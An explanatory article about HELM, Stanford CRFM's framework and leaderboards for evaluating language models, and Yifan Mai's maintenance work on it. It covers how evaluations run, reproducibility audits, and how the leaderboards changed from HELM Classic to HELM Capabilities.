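# Yifan Mai's work on HELM, Stanford's open-source framework and leaderboards for evaluating language models

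## What is HELM, and what has Yifan Mai done on it?

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an open-source Python package for testing language models, along with the public leaderboards its makers produced with it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched it in November 2022 with a paper by 50 authors. Yifan Mai, a research engineer at the center, was one of them, and by April 2025 he was the project's lead maintainer. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, which means that volunteers still fix it but no new models are added to its leaderboards.

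### What it means to evaluate a language model

A language model takes text (the prompt) and produces more text (the response). To evaluate one, a tester sends it many questions with known answers, scores each response by a fixed rule and averages the scores. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, includes this typical example: which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state? The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and a model that picks homeostasis gets the point.

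The result matters to people outside the field. Stanford HAI's *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* gives the example of a tool that flags toxic comments online. If its model cannot distinguish offensive uses of a word from satirical ones, the tool may silence the people it was supposed to protect.

A model's score also depends on how the question is presented. There are at least two sensible ways to present the homeostasis question. The tester can list all four choices with letters and ask for a letter, or put each choice in a separate prompt and see which the model rates as most probable. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried both on Meta's OPT-175B, using HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. With separate prompts, the model got 79.1% right, which put it among the most accurate models they tested. With the choices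 listed together, it got 30.2%, barely better than guessing. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the second format also included five solved examples and the first had none, but one would expect examples to help. The best format also differed from model to model, so no single format is fair to all of them.

The software version matters too. Chat models expect their input in a particular template, with markers that show whose turn it is to speak. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, the part of HELM that runs models from the sharing site Hugging Face did not apply this template before version 0.5.6. Version 0.5.6 applied it but omitted the marker that opens the model's reply, which version 0.5.7 added. Someone who tested the same chat model on the same question with three successive versions could therefore have sent it three different prompts.

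All this makes scores from different sources hard to compare. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) published a new leaderboard. Some of its scores were lower than those the models' developers had announced. The researchers could not say exactly why, since developers often keep their prompts private. But developers sometimes write prompts to suit their own model, or combine several attempts at each answer, and HELM did neither. HELM was also strict about format, so a model could lose the point for a correct answer surrounded by extra text.

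Mai ran into the same problem two years later in *HELM Long Context*, a post that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025. He compared what developers had reported about how their models handled very long documents. Several versions of the popular tests were in circulation. Google had used an internal version of one test, which outside researchers could not get, and Meta had not specified which version of another test it had used.

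### What HELM offers

The 2022 team set out to test every model on the same questions in the same way, and to publish everything. By the count of Liang and colleagues, the average model before HELM had results on only 17.9% of the tests they considered central, and the team raised that to 96.0%. Two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early one from Anthropic, had no tests in common in the papers that introduced them.

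The HELM framework is a Python package that anyone can install. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists its parts: tests in a standard format, a single interface to models from many companies, measures other than accuracy (such as bias and efficiency), and web pages for comparing results and reading individual prompts and responses. The HELM leaderboards are public tables that CRFM or a partner made with the framework, each showing many models' scores on a fixed set of tests.

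The stored prompts and responses are arguably the most useful part, because a score depends so much on things other than the model. A reader who doubts a score can open the question, see exactly what the model received and wrote back, and decide whether the response was wrong or just wordy.

Four terms recur in everything written about HELM:

- A scenario is a test: a dataset turned into instances, each with an input and reference answers.
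- An adapter is the part of HELM that turns an instance into the prompt sent to the model, including any solved examples placed before the question (in-context examples).
- A metric is a rule that turns responses into a score, such as the share that match the reference answer exactly.
- A run specification is the full recipe for one evaluation: the scenario, the adapter settings, the model and the metrics.

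The two OPT-175B results came from the same scenario and model but different adapter settings, so they had different run specifications. Quoting either result without its run specification leaves out most of the information.

### Who built it, and what Mai did

In Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang describe the first version of HELM as a year's work by a team of 50. The team drew up a taxonomy of possible tests and measures, implemented 42 scenarios with seven kinds of metric, and ran them on 30 models from 12 organisations. This took 4,939 runs and more than 17 million queries. Querying the commercial models cost about $38,000, and running the open ones used about 19,500 GPU hours.

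The 2022 paper lists three lead authors (Liang, Bommasani and Tony Lee) and six other major contributors. Mai is among the remaining 41 authors, who are listed alphabetically by first name, so his place near the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The same three lead authors wrote the launch post on CRFM's blog. The original design was therefore the team's work, and nothing in these documents supports calling Mai the creator of HELM.

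Mai worked in software infrastructure before HELM. According to *Yifan MAI* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), he worked at Google on TensorFlow, a library for building machine-learning models, on TensorFlow Extended, and on Apache Beam, a system for processing large amounts of data. He focused there on making large data jobs run efficiently. He also built web applications and back-end systems at Coursera, the online course company. The host of freeCodeCamp's *Open Weights vs Open Source*, a podcast episode with Mai, introduces him as a senior software engineer on the TensorFlow team who left the private sector for research at Stanford. Both sources name him as HELM's lead maintainer, but neither gives a start date.

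Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / yifanmai issue stats* counts 565 pull requests (proposed code changes) from Mai's account, 547 of them to HELM. Maintainers accepted 514 of the 565. Of the 18 sent to other projects, five went to the software libraries of Together, Cohere, Anthropic and Google, companies through which HELM accesses many of its models. The count doesn't measure the size of the changes, since one pull request may add a whole test and another may fix a typo, but 547 is enough to show that Mai is an active maintainer of HELM.

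Mai's account also published every release from version 0.5.2 to 0.5.7, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, but that doesn't show how much of their content Mai wrote. Version 0.5.5 introduced the tests for the HELM Capabilities leaderboard and included 31 new or updated medical scenarios and many audio ones. The notes for that version list 37 contributors, including Mai.

He wrote about the work as well. In Stanford CRFM's *Blog Posts*, which runs to November 2024, Mai is first author of three HELM posts from that year:

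- one on a leaderboard for MMLU (May)
- one on a leaderboard for Thai exams (September)
- one on connecting HELM to Unitxt, an outside library for preparing tests (September)

He co-wrote four others, on HELM Lite, instruction following, vision-language models and safety. The center's feed also lists him as the author of *HELM Long Context*, but he may have had co-authors, because the feed can omit them. It lists only Mai for the Arabic leaderboard, while the leaderboard's own page, *HELM Arabic*, lists Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025).

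Some of his HELM work was for projects that others led. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri et al., 2025) presented a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and Mai is the ninth of its ten authors.

### From launch to maintenance mode

The main dates are these:

- **17 November 2022:** CRFM launches HELM with the original paper and leaderboard, later renamed HELM Classic.
- **19 December 2023:** HELM Lite follows, a cheaper leaderboard that covers capabilities only.
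- **2025:** HELM Capabilities becomes the general leaderboard for newer models. By September, Mai is using its scores to choose models for HELM Long Context.
- **18 December 2025:** Mai, Taleb and Elhagry publish HELM Arabic, a collaboration with the company Arabic.AI.
- **30 April 2026:** CRFM releases version 0.5.16 of the package, the newest in Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026), a listing on a package index hosted at CERN.
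- **1 June 2026:** HELM enters maintenance mode.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced HELM, called it a "living benchmark", meant to keep taking in new tests, measures and models. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, however, the maintainers will add no new features to the framework and no new evaluations to the official leaderboards, and they no longer actively support research collaborations. The code and the existing leaderboards stay available. Volunteers will answer questions and deal with significant bugs when they have time, and will publish new versions of the package as needed.

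Outsiders can still contribute, within limits. The maintainers welcome notable models and model providers, notable scenarios, fixes for significant bugs, and updates that keep HELM working when a company changes its API (the interface through which software reaches a model). They define "notable" fairly broadly, as widely adopted in industry or academia, published in a peer-reviewed venue, or of significant interest to a particular community of users. They do not want new features, especially large or niche ones, "low-effort finetunes" of existing models, or "homebrew" tests. Contributors have to open an issue on GitHub and wait for a reply before submitting a pull request, or the maintainers will close it.

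Contributors can still add newly released models to the framework if the maintainers accept the work, but they cannot add them to the official leaderboards. Anyone who wants to know how a model from late 2026 would have done on HELM Capabilities has to run the tests and pay for them.

The maintainers expect the core of the framework to keep working for a long time, but many scenarios and models depend on outside services that HELM does not control. A company may retire a model or change its API in a way that breaks HELM's connection to it. The maintainers therefore advise users to check that the scenarios and models they need still work. They suggest that people who need active support consider another open-source evaluation framework, and their policy lists some alternatives. Several already existed in 2023, when Liang and colleagues compared HELM with BIG-bench, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness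 and OpenAI's evals. Users may also make their own copy of HELM under its Apache 2.0 license. The maintainers ask anyone planning a public version to talk to them first, to credit HELM and not to claim Stanford's endorsement.

Some work on HELM has continued in maintenance mode. On 3 June 2026, two days after maintenance mode began, a correction appeared on the HELM Arabic post. A bug in the leaderboard's first version had left out the passages that some questions in two of its seven tests referred to, so models had to answer without them. Mai and colleagues report that version 2.0.0 fixes this and that some scores changed slightly.

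HELM shows few signs of later activity. In a check from around November 2026, Enterprise DNA, a software directory that computes its figures from GitHub data, found no release in the previous 90 days and no change to the code in 74 days. The median wait for a first reply to an issue was 52 days. The directory is a weak source, but its figures are about what one would expect from a project run in spare time.

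The maintainers' only explanation for why HELM stopped growing is a "lack of bandwidth", which they give as the reason for ending research collaborations. That could reflect money, staffing, a change of priorities at Stanford or something else, and there is no good basis for saying which. The policy does not name the volunteers. Mai's Hugging Face profile shows him updating HELM's data in a shared store of evaluation results, but it gives no calendar date for the work and lists no job or title. It is unclear whether he is still the lead maintainer.

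## How does the HELM code run an evaluation, and can the result be repeated?

The quick-start example in HELM's documentation asks GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, ten philosophy questions from MMLU. It takes three commands (the name of the results folder, here "demo", is up to the user):

```
helm-run --run-entries mmlu:subject=philosophy,model=openai/gpt2 --suite demo --max-eval-instances 10
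helm-summarize --suite demo
helm-server --suite demo
```

The first command runs the model on the questions and scores its answers, the second builds tables from the scores, and the third opens a local website for browsing them. The run goes through the same stages as a leaderboard run with thousands of questions, but its score means very little. GPT-2 is bad at MMLU, and HELM's *Tutorial* presents the run only as a proof of concept. With four choices per question, a model guessing at random would get at least four of the ten right about 22% of the time.

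### From a line of text to a score

The string `mmlu:subject=philosophy,model=openai/gpt2` is a run entry, a shorthand from which HELM builds the full run specification. As HELM's *Run Entries* explains, the part before the colon names a Python function that creates run specifications for MMLU, and `subject=philosophy` is an argument to that function. The `model` setting instead takes a run specification and returns one or more altered copies, in this case a single copy for GPT-2. If the user writes `model=text`, HELM produces a copy for every text model it supports, so one line in a configuration file can cover enough models for a whole leaderboard.

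Next, the MMLU scenario downloads the question files and turns each question into an instance. `helm-run` then shuffles the instances and keeps ten. At this stage HELM can also make altered copies of the questions, with typos or extra spaces for example, to test whether a model can still answer them. The quick-start command doesn't turn this option on.

The adapter then writes a request for each instance. A request consists of the prompt and some settings, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), the maximum length of the response and any stop sequences (strings at which the response ends). The homeostasis question from the previous section isn't a philosophy question, but HELM treats it in the same way:

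| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Instance | The question, plus four references: anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. Homeostasis has a "correct" tag. |
| Prompt | Any solved examples, then the question, the choices labelled A to D, and "Answer:" |
| Output mapping | D means homeostasis |
| Response | D |
| Score | Exact match: 1 |

The name `openai/gpt2` identifies the model by its creator. Its deployment, `huggingface/gpt2`, runs the model on the user's own computer with Hugging Face's software. HELM then looks up the deployment in a configuration file and builds a client, the code that sends the request and collects the response.

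The run specification contains the name of the deployment but not the client's settings. HELM's *Evaluation Run Lifecycle* calls this "late binding" and says it is convenient because users can move a model to another server without changing the run specification. But two people can also use the same run specification and query differently configured copies of a model.

HELM also caches requests and their responses. If the same request comes up again, HELM can reuse the stored response, which saves money when a long run has to start over. A second run on the same computer may therefore match the first only because it reuses the same responses. The `--disable-cache` option turns the cache off, allowing an independent repeat. According to HELM's *Schemas*, each saved result records whether it came from the cache. It also records the time of the request, because a company can change the model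 behind an API without changing the model's name.

Finally, the metrics score each response and average the scores. `helm-run` saves everything in five files:

- `run_spec.json` contains the run specification.
- `scenario.json` describes the scenario and its instances.
- `scenario_state.json` contains every request and response.
- `per_instance_stats.json` contains the scores for each question.
- `stats.json` contains the averages.

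`helm-summarize` combines these files across runs into tables, including LaTeX versions that researchers can paste into papers. `helm-server` displays the results in a browser with much the same layout as the public HELM site, and includes a searchable page of runs.

### Adding a model or a test

Because the scenario, adapter, client and metrics are separate, someone who adds a test can use it on every model HELM already supports, and someone who adds a model can run the existing tests on it. HELM comes with more than a hundred tests and supports more than a hundred models.

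Most new models need no programming. HELM's *Adding New Models* uses a small open model, Pythia 70M, as its example:

1. Describe the model in `model_metadata.yaml`, in a local settings folder. The entry gives its name, creator, size and release date, and whether its weights are open.
2. Describe at least one deployment in `model_deployments.yaml`. The entry names the client, the longest prompt the model accepts, and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units the model reads).
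3. If HELM doesn't have the tokenizer, add that in a third file.
4. Try ten questions with the cache off, so that a mistake doesn't leave bad responses in it.

The instructions give the same file name for steps 1 and 2, which looks like a mistake. An older HELM page, *Adding New Clients*, has the right name for the second file. Users only have to write a new client if HELM doesn't support the model's API or the platform it runs on.

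A model can have several deployments. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, has one that runs through the company Together AI and another that runs on the user's machine. A deployment's settings can also load a model at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but can change some answers. The run specification leaves out these settings, among others.

Adding a new test requires some Python. HELM's *Adding New Scenarios* describes the two parts a developer must write: a scenario class that loads the data and returns instances, and a function that combines the scenario with an adapter and metrics to make a run specification. It provides templates for multiple-choice questions, short answers and classification, and recommends copying one. If the file with the function follows HELM's naming pattern and Python can import it, HELM finds it without changes to its own code. The developer can check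 that the parts work together by using a fake model that repeats the last word of the prompt, which is faster than using a real one.

The same instructions list named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in a text) as unsupported, along with classification where one item can have several labels. Developers can write their own adapters and metrics for unusual tasks, but with little official help. A simple new metric is a function that compares the correct answer with the model's response, according to HELM's *Code Structure* page, which is marked as possibly out of date.

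This design lets a hospital or a bank test models on data it can't publish, but nobody else can check the result. HELM's *Scenarios*, the catalogue of built-in tests, includes one on computer science education whose code is kept "for archival purposes only" because running it requires private data.

### Can someone else check the result?

"Reproducible" can mean that a reader can inspect the original run, rerun the evaluation, or get the same number from the rerun. HELM is very good at letting readers inspect the original run. It also lets them rerun the evaluation for as long as the data and the model remain available, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get the same number.

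Anyone can inspect the official runs, because their files are in public storage that requires no login. HELM's *Downloading Raw Results* lists the location of each leaderboard's files. A whole leaderboard is usually a few hundred gigabytes, and HELM Classic is more than five terabytes, but readers can download a single release or view individual responses on the website.

This is useful because HELM has had bugs that are visible in the prompts. In four question-answering scenarios, some solved examples had several acceptable answers, and HELM joined them into a single answer. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, version 0.2.4 fixed this and corrected the published scores of two model families, AI21's Jurassic-2 and Writer's Palmyra. A reader could have spotted the problem in the prompts without running anything.

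This openness has exceptions. Version 0.5.5 added encryption for the stored data of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, presumably to keep the questions out of future training data. It also added an option to hide model outputs.

### Can someone else rerun it?

HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists the configuration files and settings needed to rerun several leaderboards. HELM Classic used three trials per test before version 0.2.4 of the leaderboard, each with its own set of solved examples. It has used one trial since then, so checking an early score with the current setting would not repeat the original experiment.

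The instructions also use two different variable names for the limit on the number of questions. The script reads the limit from `MAX_EVAL_INSTANCES`, but the settings for the MMLU leaderboard set the limit of 10,000 in `NUM_EVAL_INSTANCES`, which the script never reads. A user who copies those settings as written will either keep the script's sample limit of 1,000 or pass no number at all.

The maintainers have done a fair amount to make reruns consistent. Version 0.2.3 made some scenarios read their files in a consistent order, and version 0.5.5 tied many scenarios to specific dataset revisions. Even so, they had to make their own copy of one scenario's data after the scenario broke, and repair the download link for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They have also deleted many models that were no longer available.

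Upgrading HELM can also change a run. When a model has several deployments and the user doesn't pick one, HELM uses a default. Since version 0.5.7, the default has been the last deployment in the file, and the user's list takes priority over HELM's own. Earlier versions used the first deployment and gave HELM's list priority. The same run entry can therefore send the same question to a different service after an upgrade. Installing the version of HELM that produced the original score avoids this, but it can't restore a model that a company has withdrawn.

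### Does a rerun give the same number?

The best evidence on this comes from *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a common file format for evaluation results and used it to audit some of HELM's. Mai is a co-author, so the audit is not fully independent, though it reports several failures.

They reran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM tests, making 42 comparisons in all. In each comparison, they checked every question's score against the one HELM had published. They matched questions using a fingerprint computed from each prompt and its first correct answer.

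In 39 of the 42 comparisons, both sides had questions in common that could be paired. The scores still differed in some of these, so 39 is not the number of successful reproductions. Matching scores don't imply matching text either, since two different wrong answers both get zero. All three models are small, with weights that anyone can download, so the audit can't show how well scores hold up for commercial models that change behind an API.

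#### The same seed picked different questions

All three failures were on Entity-Matching, where the task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions, numbered in the same way, but none of the fingerprints matched.

HELM builds a table of product pairs with pandas, a Python library for handling data, and then draws a random sample of rows. A fixed seed makes it draw the same row positions every time, such as the 5th and the 12th. But the two versions of pandas put the rows in different orders, so the same positions held different product pairs.

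Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM in both software environments. The older one, with pandas 2.0.3, produced the official run's questions, and the newer one, with pandas 2.3.3, produced the rerun's questions. The two runs clearly used different tests, but the lack of any overlap may slightly exaggerate the difference. The fingerprint covers the whole prompt, so a change in the solved examples at the top would alter it even if the question stayed the same.

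HELM's maintainers had already tried to prevent this kind of drift by fixing the random seed for this scenario in version 0.2.3, but other things also had to stay fixed. Sorting the rows before sampling would have helped, as would requiring an exact version of pandas. Version 0.5.7 instead loosened the version requirements for various libraries, which makes HELM easier to install alongside other software but leaves more room for such drift.

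The problem didn't show in the question numbers either, because HELM assigns them by position and all 1,000 matched. Someone who paired the questions by number would have compared scores on unrelated products and might never have noticed.

#### Pythia's answers were empty

Among the comparisons that could be paired, the largest gap was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of reasoning from facts and rules written in ordinary English. In the official results, all of Pythia's responses were blank and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia wrote answers that were mostly bad, but some earned points.

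The recipe set HELM to end each response at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's responses all began with a line break, so HELM cut off everything that followed. The published zero is therefore very weak evidence of how well Pythia reasons.

The rerun used the same recipe and a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, but the deployment was different. The official recipe didn't name a deployment, so the auditors had to work it out from HELM's lower-level files and old source code. HELM 0.3.0 apparently sent the requests to Together AI by default, whereas the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. It is still unclear why the two deployments produced such different text.

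This is an example of the late-binding problem. It is also a good reason to save responses, because a zero in a table looks like an ordinary bad score, while a row of blank responses makes it obvious that something went wrong.

#### WikiFact is random by design

On WikiFact, where models complete factual statements, the official and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Some disagreement is expected even between two runs on the same machine, because the recipe sets the temperature to 1 and requires five short responses per question.

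Batzner and colleagues give a simple model of how often two runs agree. Suppose a run has probability *p* of getting a question right. Two independent runs are both right or both wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* were the same for every question, 92% agreement would mean that *p* was about 4% or about 96%. But some questions are easier than others, which raises agreement because both runs tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong.

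This shows that randomness could explain the figure, but it isn't a strong test, because any level of agreement from 50% to 100% fits some value of *p*. The official files also contain only one response per question, even though the recipe asked for five, while the rerun's files contain all five. The rerun therefore had more chances to get each question right, which may account for some of the disagreement. Running the local version twice and comparing the two runs would show how much is due to chance alone.

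#### Some differences have no known cause

Several other comparisons did not fully agree, even though they had no mismatched questions, blank responses or random sampling. The auditors checked a sample and found that most answers matched, but the model had answered some questions differently. Most of these cases involved Pythia.

They suspect the software and hardware that ran the model. The two sides may have used different copies of the weights, numerical precision, tokenizers or low-level code for generating text, and any of these can change a model's answer. The surviving records don't contain enough detail to tell which it was.

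## How did the leaderboards change from HELM Classic to HELM Capabilities?

CRFM's general leaderboards became smaller and harder. HELM Classic had 42 scenarios in 2022, HELM Lite had ten in 2023 and HELM Capabilities had five in 2025. CRFM also changed how it prompted the models, graded their answers and turned the scores into a ranking. Any of these changes can change a model's rank even if the model stays the same.

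### HELM Classic

Of HELM Classic's 42 scenarios, 16 were core tests, such as question answering and summarisation. The other 26 looked at narrower matters, such as reasoning or whether a model repeats copyrighted text. Liang and colleagues scored the core tests in seven ways where they could:

- **Accuracy:** how often the model is right.
- **Calibration:** whether its confidence matches how often it is right.
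- **Robustness:** whether it copes with typos and other small changes to the question.
- **Fairness:** whether it does as well when, for example, the question is in a different dialect.
- **Bias:** whether it favours some groups, for example by linking certain jobs to men.
- **Toxicity:** how often it writes something offensive.
- **Efficiency:** how much time and computing it needs.

The launch post, Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), called for turning each scenario into prompts the same way for every model. This is hard because the best format differs between models, and the problem recurred in every later leaderboard.

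### HELM Lite

A year later, Liang and colleagues called the original "quite heavyweight" and made these cuts for HELM Lite:

| HELM Classic | HELM Lite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs per test, each with different solved examples | One run | Less to run; the team hoped that overall results would stay stable |
| Altered copies of questions, to measure robustness and fairness | None | These scores had closely tracked accuracy |
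| Calibration | Dropped | Many newer models' APIs did not give probabilities |
| Perplexity (how well a model predicts ordinary text) | Dropped | Same problem with probabilities, plus difficulties with long documents |
| A search test, MS MARCO | Dropped | Very expensive to run |

Some of these reasons are better than others. The team used Classic's own data to justify dropping the altered questions, though it limited that argument to the simple measures it had used there. It only hoped that a single run would be enough, and acknowledged that individual scores would vary more. It dropped calibration, which still mattered, because companies had stopped providing the numbers needed to measure it.

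The savings allowed HELM Lite to add US medical licensing questions (MedQA), legal tasks (LegalBench) and translation into English from five languages (WMT14). It used at most 1,000 instances per scenario, and only five of MMLU's 57 subjects and five of LegalBench's 162 tasks.

HELM Lite also had to accommodate chat models. Classic's prompts gave the model a few solved questions and relied on it to continue the pattern. That suits a base model, which continues text, but a chat model tends to reply with a conversational paragraph instead. Where a company offered both kinds, as Meta did with Llama 2, the team tested the base model. For GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, the team had only the chat-style model, so on tasks that required a written answer it put extra instructions around the prompt, ending with a reminder that following the format was critical.

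This helped, but models still lost points over format. Liang and colleagues defended the penalty by arguing that a program reading the answer needs it in the right format, even if a person wouldn't care. GPT-4 came first in December 2023, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse, which they thought was because it followed instructions less well. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had the best score on MedQA, where the answer is a single letter. Someone choosing a model to answer medical questions could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

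### A ranking can change when no score does

HELM Classic and HELM Lite both ranked models by mean win rate. On each scenario, this takes the share of the other models that a model beats, and then it averages the shares over all scenarios. With *M* models and *S* scenarios, the mean win rate of a model is:

(1/*S*) × the sum, over all scenarios, of (number of models it beats) / (*M* − 1)

The advantage of mean win rate is that the scenarios don't need to share a scale. HELM Lite scored translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and multiple-choice questions by exact match. Liang and colleagues considered it dubious to average such different scores. They also pointed out the disadvantage that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

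Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.48 | – | 0.11 |

With only A and B in the table, B wins two of the three scenarios and leads by 2/3 to 1/3. When C and D join, both beat B on the first scenario, so B still gets 0 there and A still gets 1. On the other two, B still gets 1, but A now beats two of the three other models and rises from 0 to 2/3. A's average becomes (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or 0.78, while B's stays at 0.67. A now leads, although neither A nor B has answered any new questions. A has the higher mean score with or without C and D.

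A second weakness is that B's lead of 0.02 on the third scenario counts for as much as A's lead of 0.20 on the first. If A had scored 0.73 instead of 0.70 on the third scenario, it would have won the comparison by 2/3 to 1/3.

Both weaknesses are awkward for a leaderboard that keeps adding new models and has many close scores. HELM also had a bug in how it handled ties, which version 0.5.4 of the package fixed, according to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms. The same version added averages to the tables that `helm-summarize` produces.

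### Why developers' MMLU scores weren't comparable

By 2024 nearly every company announcing a model quoted its MMLU score. In May of that year, Mai and Liang published *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, which explained why readers couldn't compare these scores and introduced a leaderboard based on the full test of 57 subjects.

Their clearest example was Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra. Google reported a score of 90.04%, with the model reasoning step by step before answering, and compared it with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 using ordinary prompting with five solved examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting, so the choice of method determined which model came out ahead.

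Mai and Liang also had trouble with unpublished prompts, and found that most developers did not report using an open-source framework. The GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers reported results for internal versions of the models that outsiders could not access.

Mai and Liang pointed out that scores from the same open-source framework can be compared directly. That often isn't true of scores from different frameworks. In 2023 Hugging Face reported that Meta's LLaMA 65B got 63.7% on MMLU under HELM but 48.8% under EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which presented and scored the questions differently.

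Mai and Liang then tested the models themselves and set their results beside the developers' figures for 25 of them. Most were close, but some differed by up to five percentage points:

| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
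| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

In the full list, all eight closed models scored lower under HELM than their developers had reported, by about three points on average. The 17 open-weight models scored about half a point higher than reported on average, and Mistral was the only one to fall by more than 0.2 points.

The comparison can't show whether the closed companies inflated their scores, because there are more innocent possible explanations. The closed models were mostly chat models, which do less well on prompts made of solved examples, and in some cases HELM tested a different version from the one in the developer's paper.

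HELM's own prompts weren't quite identical either. Anthropic's API rejected Claude 2 prompts that lacked its required conversation format, so Mai and Liang had to add it. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they added "Answer with only a single letter." They also asked every model to write out its answer, whereas some earlier MMLU tests had compared the probabilities of the possible answers. As with calibration, too many companies no longer provided those probabilities.

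### HELM Capabilities

Stanford CRFM (2025) launched HELM Capabilities on 20 March 2025 with 22 models. The team picked one scenario to test each of five abilities. It looked for scenarios that were recent, clear, widely used and reproducible, and on which the best models were not yet close to the maximum score.

| Scenario | What it tests | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with up to ten choices per question | Matching the correct choice |
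| GPQA | Graduate-level science reasoning | Matching the correct choice |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | A script |
| WildBench | Realistic conversations | Three language models |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics | Three language models |

CRFM presented HELM Capabilities as its latest thinking on testing general abilities, and the leaderboard's design makes the reasons for moving on from HELM Lite fairly clear. Harder tests replaced Lite's MMLU and its school and competition mathematics. IFEval and WildBench added instruction following and dialogue, two gaps that CRFM had pointed out in Lite, but the new leaderboard dropped medicine, law and translation. Safety had already moved to separate leaderboards on the same code, HELM Safety and the regulation-based AIR-Bench. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) explained that this was because developers had no standard set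 of safety tests.

HELM Capabilities also treated answer format differently. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, prompts no longer included solved examples. Models reasoned step by step before stating their choice, and HELM searched the response for it. The official GPQA instructions were to write "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", but some models put the letter in bold, some wrapped the sentence in mathematical notation and some added the text of the answer. The official search pattern missed many of these variations, so the team broadened it. Under Lite's approach, a model might have lost those points. HELM Capabilities instead tested instruction following separately with IFEval, which includes a prompt for a summary of at least 300 words without any commas.

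#### Language models as graders

HELM Capabilities used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as graders because no simple rule can grade a conversation. On WildBench, each grader scored the response from 1 to 10 against a checklist. On Omni-MATH, each grader decided whether the model's answer was equivalent to the correct one. HELM averaged the three graders' results on both benchmarks.

CRFM used three graders because a grader sometimes returned its verdict in a form that HELM couldn't read, which often meant that a good answer got no credit, and because a grader may favour models similar to itself. Averaging reduces this favouritism but doesn't remove it. Two of the graders, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also evaluated, and both finished in the top ten. But DeepSeek v3, which isn't related to any of the graders, came first on WildBench, so favouritism can't have been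 overwhelming.

The team also replaced Omni-MATH's official grading instructions with instructions from HELM Safety, after people checked some early results and found that the official ones led graders to misread long, incorrect answers. This probably made the grades more accurate, but HELM's Omni-MATH scores therefore come from a different procedure than the original paper's.

#### The new ranking rule

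HELM Capabilities ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate. HELM rescaled WildBench scores to between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so 8 out of 10 became 0.78, and then took an unweighted average of the five scenario scores. Stanford CRFM said it made the change because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the table, and because small differences in scores can reverse the order of models.

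The top five in March 2025 were:

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.679 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.665 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.657 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.653 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash came first mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Writer's Palmyra-X-004 was best on IFEval but only about ninth overall. The gap between first and second place was 0.005, so a different sample of questions might have reversed their order.

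The launch post also gives conflicting model versions. Its list of models includes the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its results table has the November and October versions. It's worth checking the individual runs before quoting those scores.

#### Scores still differed between leaderboards

CRFM compared its MMLU-Pro results with those from other sources and found large differences. Qwen2.5 72B scored 55.3% on HELM, 51.4% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 71.6% on the test's official leaderboard, while its developer reported 58.1%. All seven models tested on both HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard scored higher on HELM. CRFM found that its results followed the official and developers' figures more closely than those of other outside leaderboards did.

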